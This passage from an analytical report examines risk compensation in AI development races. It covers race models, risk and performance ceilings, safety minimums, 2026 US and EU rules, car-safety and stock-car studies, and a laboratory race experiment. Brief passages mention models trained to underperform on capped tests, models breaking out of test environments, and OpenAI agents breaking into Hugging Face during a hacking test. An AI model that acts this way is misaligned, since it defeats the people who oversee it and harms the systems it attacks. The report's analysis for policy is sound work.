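*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing mainly as a way to persuade states to join a treaty. States that are not at the forefront of AI would get resources and technology in return for joining. The report also cites a suggestion by Claire Dennis and colleagues that leading states might like the arrangement because it would increase their share of the world market. Sharing could leave fewer states outside an agreement, but it would do less to ease a race between the two leaders unless each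 expected a substantial share from the other.

### Publishing capability findings

Rivals could also share the lead itself. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then advance together, so speed no longer improves any lab's chance of winning the prize.

Publishing everything also makes each lab weigh the hazard its research adds at every lab, because the findings move them all forward. When labs work separately, one lab's extra research makes only its own systems more dangerous. Labs that publish everything therefore slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. The risk is about half what it would be if speed earned no prize but the labs kept their findings private.

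The result concerns sharing findings about capability, not safety. In the earlier ratio contest, sharing safety findings could undo the gain from one rival being ahead on safety.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps its head start until then, so labs still have some reason to race. Labs can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that work. And foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. The model leaves out those rivals, so it cannot show whether domestic labs would still slow down if publishing helped a competitor abroad that published nothing in return.

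## Safety minimums, risk limits and performance limits

Governments can also regulate the tradeoff between safety and performance directly. They could require developers to do a minimum amount of safety work or use a particular safety technology, or they could limit risk, performance or speed. Developers would still be competing under any of these rules, so they will use any remaining freedom to improve their chances of winning. The same safety discovery can therefore lower risk under one rule and raise performance under another.

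### Two rivals under different rules

In the ratio contest between two equal rivals, with enmity and decisiveness at 1 and no performance ceiling, each rival chooses a performance of A/2 and the risk of disaster is 39%. If a regulator makes both adopt safety technology that is twice as good, they also double their performance, so the risk stays at 39%.

Suppose the regulator instead limits each system's risk to 5%. Each rival's performance then can't exceed about 0.051 × A, and both reach that limit because each would gain by exceeding it. A third option is to limit performance to 0.1, whatever the safety technology.

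| Safety technology A | Performance with no rule | Risk with no rule | Performance under a 5% risk ceiling | Risk under a 5% risk ceiling | Risk under a performance ceiling of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.05 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 0.10 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 39% | 0.21 | 5% | 2.5% |

*Calculated as an illustration.*

Under the risk ceiling, every later improvement in safety technology goes into performance. The offset share is 1, as it is with no rule, but the risk stays at 5% instead of 39%. Under the performance ceiling, the offset share is 0, and the whole improvement goes into safety. The risk ceiling is safer until A reaches about 1.95, after which the performance ceiling is safer. If the regulator kept raising the performance ceiling in proportion to A, it would in effect be imposing a risk ceiling.

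Either ceiling benefits the rivals themselves. At A = 1, the 5% risk ceiling raises each rival's expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.475, because each still has an even chance of winning and is much more likely to survive.

Ceilings are especially useful where a discovery would otherwise increase risk. In the difference contest, the risk jumped from 0 to about 86% when A passed 1. A 5% risk ceiling would have limited it to 5%, and a performance ceiling of 0.1 would have limited it to about 9%. In the example from Safety Not Guaranteed, total risk rose from 3.7% to 17.1% when the risk of full deployment fell from 22% to 16%. If no state could deploy at the limit of its knowledge before mastering the technology, total risk would have stayed at 3.7%.

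The effect of a safety minimum depends on whether it applies to an input or a result. Armstrong and colleagues' race model represents a team's precautions by its survival probability, so a minimum of 0.95 is equivalent to a 5% risk ceiling. Safety technology, budgets and testing hours are inputs, and a developer can meet a minimum for any of them while building something more dangerous.

### Three AI labs under different rules

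An input minimum does more good in the takeoff model in which three AI labs choose how fast to advance. The labs put 5% of their computing power into safety research, and Gan calculated the effect of requiring every lab to put in more.

The next table also includes a proposal from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. Under this proposal, the US government would require AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, so the two minimums together would limit how fast capabilities advance.

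| Rule for all three labs | Safety research | Capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| At least 10% for safety | 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| At least 25% for safety | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| At least 70% for customers | 5% | 25% | 66% |
| At least 25% for safety and 70% for customers | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| Speed that is jointly best for the labs | 5% | 0.06% | 5.8% |
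| The same, with 25% for safety | 25% | Set jointly | 4.1% |

*Results from Gan's model. The row with both minimums is calculated from its equations as an illustration.*

When every lab must put 25% of its computing power into safety, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk still falls by more than 21 percentage points. According to the model's equations, it would have fallen to about 46% if research had stayed at 50%, so the offset share is only about a quarter.

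The minimum helps because the labs can gain only a little speed from it. Their pace grows with the square root of the computing power they put into research, so the takeoff shortens only from 18 months to about 16. During that time they learn about safety 1.6 times as fast as before, and they finish with roughly 40% more safety knowledge. In the two-rival race, by contrast, better technology let both rivals double their performance at no extra risk.

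The model may overstate the response because Gan's labs get no value from serving customers, so they give up all the computing power used for that to go faster. A company that needs revenue would be unlikely to do so. The same assumption makes it hard to explain why the labs would need a minimum, since, as Gan notes, a lab in the model that could choose its own safety share would move computing power from customers to safety.

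Limiting speed reduces the risk much more than raising safety effort does. The jointly best speed lowers the risk from 75% to 5.8% with no extra safety research, and adding the 25% safety minimum lowers it by less than two more percentage points. However, that speed lengthens the takeoff to 69 months. If a common rule may delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47%.

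The AI Futures Project also expects some safety research to make models more capable, by about as much as another 5% of computing power would. In Gan's model, this added capability would raise the risk under the two combined minimums from 12% to about 19%.

### Where the extra time goes

The AI Futures Project points out another weakness of a fixed limit on research computing power, which is that it adds most of the extra time early in the takeoff, when systems are less dangerous and less able to help with safety research. In Gan's equations, cutting capability research from 50% to 5% lengthens the takeoff by about 15 months, but only one of those months falls in the second half of the capability scale, where three quarters of the hazard is. The early months still help, because labs keep the safety knowledge they gain.

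Under a risk ceiling, developers could move quickly while the hazard was low but would have to slow down as it rose. Nobody can say in advance how long the delay would be. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), contrasts risk ceilings with rules that fix the dates of development and let the risk vary with how productive safety research turns out to be.

Governments may want to promise both a maximum monthly hazard and a deadline. To stay under the maximum, developers need a certain amount of safety knowledge before the deadline. A regulator can therefore guarantee both only if it can rule out very unproductive safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates how productive the research must be by considering an extreme plan, in which the lab first devotes all its computing power to safety and then develops at full speed with the knowledge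 it has gained. With better evidence about the productivity of safety research, customers have to give up less under the guarantee.

### What regulators would have to measure

A risk ceiling requires someone to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors the same access to a company that its employees have, then taking a weighted average of their estimates. Its example of a limit is a 1% chance per month, for each company, of an existential catastrophe such as AI permanently taking power from humanity. It admits that this is enormously higher than the limit in aviation, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Even so, it thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay under 1% during a rapid takeoff.

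Overestimating safety weakens a risk ceiling. In the two-rival race, if assessors believe safety technology is twice as good as it is, they will allow twice the performance, and a 5% ceiling will permit a true risk of nearly 10%. If they overestimate it tenfold, the ceiling doesn't constrain the rivals at all, and the risk is 39%, the same as without a rule.

Methods for making such estimates are at an early stage. In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that regulators do not yet have the necessary evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control or a system of certified assessors, and that these will take several years to build.

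The AI Futures Project also worries that companies will press assessors to find their systems safe, and that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A rule about computing power is harder to use against one company because every company faces the same percentage.

Performance is easier to measure than risk, but companies can manipulate the measurement. If a regulator caps scores on a set of tests, a company could train its model to do badly on those tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch most such attempts by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

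It also suggests a performance limit that doesn't depend on a score. Companies could automate their AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors could check when training finished, though they would still have to decide which uses count as AI research. The rule would slow development most if AI were speeding up its own progress, and would be a small burden otherwise.

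A safety minimum is difficult to apply because auditors must decide what counts as safety work. They can measure computing power, but a project may advance both safety and capability, and the company knows more about the project than the auditors do. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of any work for which they report computing power as safety research. A company that used that computing power for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

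Companies may keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, and the safety findings may then apply poorly to their real systems. The proposal therefore allows some redactions and would start with a minimum of around 5%. A minimum that low would do little harm even if companies found a way to spend all the money on capability, and the government could raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

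### Cheating, and developers outside the rule

Each rival would prefer the rule to bind only the other. In the two-rival race with A = 1 and a 5% risk ceiling, a rival that secretly ignores the ceiling does best by choosing a performance of 0.20, four times what the ceiling allows. This raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80% and its expected payoff from 0.475 to 0.65, while the total risk rises to 16%.

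Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat if they disqualify those they catch before the race ends. In this example, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught is above 27%. A fine that left the cheat in the race might not be enough, since the prize could be worth far more than any fine.

The same figures apply if one rival is openly outside the rule, for example because it is in another country. The 16% risk is much lower than 39%, because the unregulated rival has less reason to push performance when its opponent is so far behind. But the regulated rival wins only 20% of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.19, compared with 0.30 without the rule, so it would have good reason to oppose a rule that applied only to itself.

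In Gan's model, too, a limit on research that binds only one of the three labs has less than a third of the effect it would have if it bound all three.

The AI Futures Project argues that a national limit on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable. This argument is weaker if Chinese companies depend less on American work than the group assumes. The group would set the permitted risk at a level the United States could achieve alone, then tighten the limit if China regulated similarly and loosen it if China sped up.

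### Limits that are too high or too low

A ceiling far above what developers would choose has no immediate effect. They can put all the gains from better safety technology into performance until they reach the ceiling, as in the earlier ratio contest with a ceiling of 2.

A performance limit set at the developers' current level changes nothing at first, but it prevents later risk compensation. If the regulator caps the two rivals' performance at 0.5 when A is 1, and A then doubles, the risk falls from 39% to 22% instead of staying at 39%. Developers may accept such a limit more readily than one that makes them withdraw something they already use.

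A limit set too low deprives society of the technology's benefits, and this loss grows as the technology becomes safer. Suppose, as in the earlier dangerous valley example, that society gains one unit for each unit of performance and values going without the technology at 3.

| Safety technology A | Value with no rule | Value under a 5% risk ceiling | Value under a performance ceiling of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
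| 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

*Society's expected utility, calculated as an illustration.*

Both ceilings benefit society when the technology is dangerous but harm it a lot when A is 10. The performance ceiling does the most harm because it never rises. The result depends heavily on how bad a disaster is. A society that valued going without the technology at 30 would still prefer either ceiling at A = 10, because it would lose much more in a disaster.

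A regulator could revise a performance ceiling every few years as the evidence improved. Each revision would let developers turn some of the accumulated safety gain into performance, but only after someone had decided the benefits were worth the risk.

### When a safety minimum is the better choice

A regulator that can't measure risk can't enforce a risk ceiling. It will also struggle to set a performance ceiling, because it doesn't know which level is dangerous. It may still be able to measure computing power, or check that a company ran a test and fixed the problems it found. In that case, a safety minimum is worth having if developers are unlikely to offset much of the safety gain by taking more risk to improve performance.

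Safety requirements deliver their full benefit when developers are already going as fast as they can. The two reckless rivals who always built at maximum performance kept the whole benefit of better safety technology, and a rule that forced them to adopt it would have the same effect. A measure that fixes a flaw common to every version of a system also delivers its full benefit.

A minimum on safety spending can also prevent crowding out. In the race where rivals bought safety and performance with the same money, they lost part of a safety gain because they cut their safety budgets. A rule that held those budgets at their old level would have preserved the whole gain.

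Safety minimums are least useful when fear is holding developers back and the required technology makes much more powerful systems seem acceptable. A performance ceiling can prevent the move to such systems, even if the ceiling is only roughly right. Under the ceiling of 0.1, requiring both rivals to use technology twice as good nearly halves the risk, while the same requirement without a ceiling leaves the risk unchanged.

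### Rules and proposals as of December 2026

Of the five rules and proposals in the table, only the AI Futures Project's would have the government set the limit on risk. The others leave that decision to the developer.

| Rule or proposal | What it controls | Legal force | Where the benefit of a safer technique goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary | Lower risk, more performance or both, as each company chooses |
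| EU code of practice | Risk, under criteria the developer writes | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Mainly more performance if the developer is at its own limit; otherwise as it chooses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety plans, incident reports and audits | Binding | As each company chooses, within its own plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | Binding | As each company chooses, within its own plan |
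| AI Futures Project's risk cap | Each company's risk per month | Proposal | More speed at the same monthly risk, and possibly a lower total |

*The last column applies this section's analysis to each rule.*

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor then examines the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The companies promise to keep their models from hacking into systems, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they have not agreed on a common auditor or a single testing method.

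On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and write their own minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. The board committees are also supposed to hold their first compliance reviews by then.

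The Accord contains no limit on risk, performance or speed. Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race in the takeoff model, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety research, as the 25% minimum did, or by making that research more productive, but the labs would offset part of either gain by speeding up.

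But Gan's model can't represent how companies would respond to what the audits find. For example, an auditor who found that an AI model could break out of its test environment might persuade the company to delay it. The Accord says its steps may later become law. Making them compulsory would help with enforcement but would still leave each company free to choose its speed. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

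The EU code of practice offers developers of general-purpose AI models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, a developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the model against them and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a template for the required documents, with sections on deciding whether to accept a risk and on when the developer expects to reach higher risk tiers.

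The code's requirement that a model meet its developer's risk criteria before release is a kind of risk ceiling. If a model fails the criteria and a new safeguard brings it within them, the developer can release it. Because the developer writes the criteria, competition can also affect how strict they are. If a developer is already well inside its criteria, the code doesn't push it to use a new technique for either performance or safety.

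Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. They must also report before deploying a new model, report serious safety incidents and have an independent audit every year.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums alone would be unlikely to stop a company that expected to win a market worth billions by breaking its own safety plan.

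New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025 and later amended, has much the same requirements as Illinois's law, except for the annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the New York and Illinois laws both follow California's template. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since a federal law is unlikely soon.

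An audit of this kind checks whether a company follows its plan. If the plan sets a firm limit on risk or capability, the law makes that limit harder to ignore, at least until the company rewrites it. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' plans sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Without such a threshold, a company could use a safer technique to justify a more powerful model and still pass its audit.

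The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on each company's assessed risk is the best of its proposals, if assessors can measure risk well. It expects companies under the cap to cooperate on safer methods, even ones that are ten times less efficient, because those methods would lower every company's measured risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could also advance faster, which the group considers an advantage because more capable models could then help with safety research.

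Under a monthly cap on risk, the total risk still depends on how many companies there are and how long the danger lasts. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a total of about 40% after 17 months, and six companies get there in half the time. If a safety discovery lets the three companies finish the dangerous period in 12 months at the same monthly risk, the total falls to about 30%, even though they have used the whole discovery to go faster. This assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If it doesn't, going faster doesn't lower the total in this way, and the government would have to tighten the cap for the discovery to reduce risk.

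## Measured behaviour: car safety rules, stock-car racing and a laboratory AI race

Most measurements of risk compensation come from studies of driving. After a government or a racing league makes cars safer, researchers check whether people drive more dangerously. One laboratory experiment from July 2026 is closer to the race models, because pairs of volunteers competed to develop a technology and chose how much risk to take.

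### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety devices in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about a sixth.

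Peltzman estimated how the death rate varied with economic and other conditions, then used the estimates to predict how many people would have died without the rules, which began in 1966. Actual deaths were about the same as predicted. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". If the engineers were right about the devices, the offset share was about 1.

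He did find some evidence that fewer car occupants were dying, but also more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. This fitted his theory, in which drivers choose how intensely to drive. Faster driving saves time but makes a crash more likely, and drivers accept a higher risk of crashing when a crash is less likely to hurt them. Seat belts and padded instrument panels do not protect pedestrians from the extra crashes.

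The weak point of Peltzman's study is his prediction of deaths without the rules. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the US death rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. Six years of such a decline lowers the rate by about a sixth, as much as the safety devices were supposed to, so a modest error in the trend could hide their whole effect or create a false one. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction.

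Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had used unsuitable measures and had not separated motorcycles from cars. After correcting these problems, he found with the same kind of model that regulation had reduced deaths and that pedestrian deaths were unaffected. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 to estimate that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths over those four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, the opposite of what Peltzman had found. But better brakes can protect pedestrians directly, so this doesn't rule out some compensation.

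Peltzman has since conceded much of the criticism. He told Chris Strong, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that the study was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the idea of an offsetting response and thinks only its size remains in debate. He had also put the point more cautiously in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), which described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. His colleague Randall Kroszner concludes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that seat belts did save lives and that more reckless driving offset part of the benefit.

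### Later studies of ordinary drivers

Most later tests found some offsetting behaviour, but nearly all used totals for whole countries, states or cities. Such totals don't show which drivers have the safer cars. If careful drivers buy the safer cars first, those cars will look safer than they are. The same problem affects Robertson's comparison of regulated and unregulated vehicles.

In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) therefore followed individual drivers. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State about their cars and matched the answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have both devices. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither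 device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

The data support that explanation only weakly. The study did not measure speed, and only 16 of the 646 accidents in the original sample caused an evident injury or worse. Engineers expected airbags to prevent a fifth of injuries, or about three of those 16 accidents if every car had an airbag. Fewer than a third of the cars had one, so the expected effect was even smaller and would be very hard to detect.

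The collision result also makes the airbag case harder to explain. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so drivers who responded to them by driving more dangerously should have crashed more often, but the study found no significant increase. They may have crashed equally often at higher speeds, but there is no speed data to check this. For antilock brakes, which should prevent collisions, the lack of an effect fits compensation better, though it also fits the simpler explanation that many drivers didn't use the brakes properly.

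Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, used individual accident reports and concluded that both aggressive and inattentive driving increase as conditions become safer. But accident reports leave out everyone who avoided an accident, which Maheshri and Winston consider a fatal flaw in much of the research, including studies that find large benefits from safety devices. Some of these studies compare a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same crash. This comparison can measure the direct effect of a belt once a crash has happened, but not whether wearing it made the driver more likely to crash.

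Maheshri and Winston are also sceptical of driving simulators and other controlled settings, because people in no physical or financial danger have little reason to trade safety for speed. Data on whole populations avoid both problems but can answer only a few questions, since researchers need something like a natural experiment. They describe their own judgement as stringent, and it leaves the offset share for ordinary driving unsettled. But the evidence that safety rules saved lives makes a share of 1 or more unlikely for the American rules as a whole.

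### Stock-car racing

Professional racing avoids several of these difficulties. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out that in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled and the safety equipment is compulsory. Careful drivers therefore can't choose safer cars than other drivers. The economist Russell Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that researchers can compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars change.

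Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993 in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* and found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Accidents increased but total injuries still fell, according to a passage from their conclusion quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (Microeconomics and Behaviour, 2010). The added recklessness therefore offset only part of the safety gain.

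*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) examines the introduction of the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash (Perfect Substitute, *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, 2009). Accidents on the track became more common, but Econlib quotes the paper's finding that the device almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. Drivers thus kept most of the benefit, while the risk increased for spectators and pit crews, who gained nothing from the device.

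The clearest estimate of the effect's size comes from Andrew Maness's analysis of 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013, which the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) summarises. When driver safety improved by 10%, recklessness rose by up to 3.8%. The HANS device, softer track barriers and a safer car design together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%. Suppose a 10% safety improvement would cut injuries by 10% if driving didn't change, and that injuries rise in proportion to recklessness. With a 3.8% rise in recklessness, injuries would fall by only 6.6%, so the offset share would be about a third.

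Compensation seems to have been stronger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* finds that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset share of about 1. The response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened, which suggests that drivers respond especially strongly to protection that makes a crash easier to survive.

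These results fit Trammell's suggestion that racing drivers are further below the performance ceiling than ordinary drivers, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the ceiling from other differences. Racing drivers also have rivals and may be unusually willing to take risks, and the better data on racing make any response easier to detect. A driver who crashes usually loses the race, and equipment that protects the driver's body doesn't remove that reason to be careful. This may help explain why NASCAR drivers offset only part of the safety gain.

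### A laboratory AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned the player more that round. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

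The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk throughout.

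The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis uses 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Resulting average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |

*The last column multiplies the first and third, as an illustration.*

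If risk compensation were strong, unsafe choices should become more common as the maximum risk falls. In the preregistered comparison between maximum risks of 90% and 60%, the two groups behaved almost identically, so the offset share is about zero. The 60% group had room to compensate fully, since choosing unsafe 85% of the time would have exposed its players to the same average risk as the 90% group.

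Unsafe choices were about 8 percentage points more common in the 10% group. (One figure caption in the paper mistakenly reverses the direction.) Risk compensation predicts this difference, but the evidence is weak for three reasons.

- The researchers added this group after seeing the first results, so they hadn't registered the comparison in advance.
- The groups differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.
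- The difference is statistically significant if each participant counts as an independent case, but partners influenced each other. It is not significant in the regressions that allow for this and control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

Even if the difference is real, the offset share between 60% and 10% is only about 0.03. It could have reached at most about 0.16, because a player who chose unsafe in every round would still have faced a risk of only 10%.

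### Following the rival and falling behind

The rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the level of risk did. In the regressions without interactions between the variables, a participant's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This suggests one player's risk-taking can spread to the other.

Part of that association may reflect lasting differences between pairs. In the regression planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the rival's unsafe move raises the odds by only about a third, and the effect falls just short of statistical significance. But pairs may differ because the partners have been copying each other from the start, in which case this regression understates the effect.

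The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, the odds of a participant choosing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step further ahead they were. This effect is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the regression leaves out the participant's first move. When the participant had chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with bigger leads associated with more unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes.

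Participants also chose between gambles in a separate task. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development, so a general taste for risk doesn't seem to explain their development choices.

### The evolutionary game behind the experiment

The design comes from a model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), in which developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. Some developers always develop safely and others never do. An unsafe developer advances s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p.

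Suppose the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, and measure payoffs as a fraction of the prize per round at safe speed. Two safe players get ½ each. An unsafe player gets (1 − p)s against a safe one, who gets nothing, and (1 − p)s/2 against another unsafe one. Two thresholds follow:

Everyone is better off if all are safe when p > 1 − 1/s

Safe behaviour tends to spread when p > 1 − 1/(3s)

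The second threshold is the level of p at which both types do equally well against an even mixture of the two. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between these values, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off without it.

This model predicts extreme risk compensation around the upper threshold. If a discovery lowers p from 80% to 75%, a population that was almost entirely safe becomes almost entirely unsafe, and its members' actual risk rises from near zero to near 75%. As in the difference contest, this happens because nothing restrains the players once the unsafe option becomes the better choice.

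The experiment should have shown such a jump, because the same calculation with its payoffs puts the upper threshold at about 66%, between the 60% and 90% groups. Two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe could expect 27 each at 60% and 7 at 90%. But people chose unsafe just as often at 90% as at 60%.

To explain this, Fernández Domingos and Han added two kinds of player who copy the rival's previous move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. In equilibrium, players then choose unsafe throughout at 10% and 60%, while at 90% both start safe and stay safe. A copier who starts safe against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the rest of the race, which is an advantage at 90% because the loser can't suffer a setback.

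The extended model still predicts a sharp change between 60% and 90% if players reliably copy the more successful strategy. It comes close to the observed choices only when copying is very noisy. At the best-fitting values, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 units more has only a 62% chance of switching, compared with 50% if they ignored the payoffs. A model this noisy will predict similar behaviour in all three groups, so its fit is weak evidence of why people chose as they did.

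Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that unsafe development is much less common in their simulations when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Giving every player the same small number of competitors makes almost no difference.

### Private setbacks and shared disasters

None of these studies includes a disaster that ruins every competitor. A racing crash can injure other people, but the sport continues, and in the laboratory race a setback did not harm the other player. In most of the race models, by contrast, each side has reason to fear its rival's system as well as its own. The studies therefore can't show whether that fear makes competitors more careful or, as in Safety Not Guaranteed, makes a leader deploy early to keep a reckless rival from going first.

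These studies are still relevant to how the models treat a competitor's own danger. Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements could still backfire when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, which is close to the position of a racing driver or a participant in the experiment. The racing studies support the prediction that competitors take more risk when their own danger falls. They don't show a backfire for the drivers, although spectators and pit crews did become less safe. The laboratory race provides little support for either prediction.

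Other predictions remain untested. The experiment kept the prize and the players' information the same in every group, so it can't show what happens when rivals share the prize or don't know who is ahead. None of the studies changed only the performance ceiling.

Racing drivers also see many crashes and can learn from them how well a new device protects them, whereas developers can't learn the risk of a global catastrophe from repeated experience. In Trammell's model, how much developers compensate depends on how much safer they believe a discovery has made them.

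In a closer test, either player's setback would wipe out both players' earnings, and researchers would lower the risk partway through the race. They could then see whether the same people changed their behaviour, and whether they changed it less when the loser received a share of the prize.

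## Whether AI developers are holding back performance for safety

Better safety technology can lead a developer to take more risk only if fear was holding it back, so the models predict little risk compensation from developers already pushing performance as far as they can. In 2024, Trammell agreed with a reader that AI developers were showing little restraint. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped training or withheld models several times, citing safety. Most of these delays lasted weeks, so developers now have some restraint to relax if safety improves, but probably not much.

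Some delays have causes other than safety. A developer that is waiting for more computer chips won't go any faster when its system becomes safer. A developer can also hold back one part of performance and not another. For example, it may train models as fast as it can but limit who uses them.

### OpenAI's pauses and releases

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it responded by halting research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said the security work had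 brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work.

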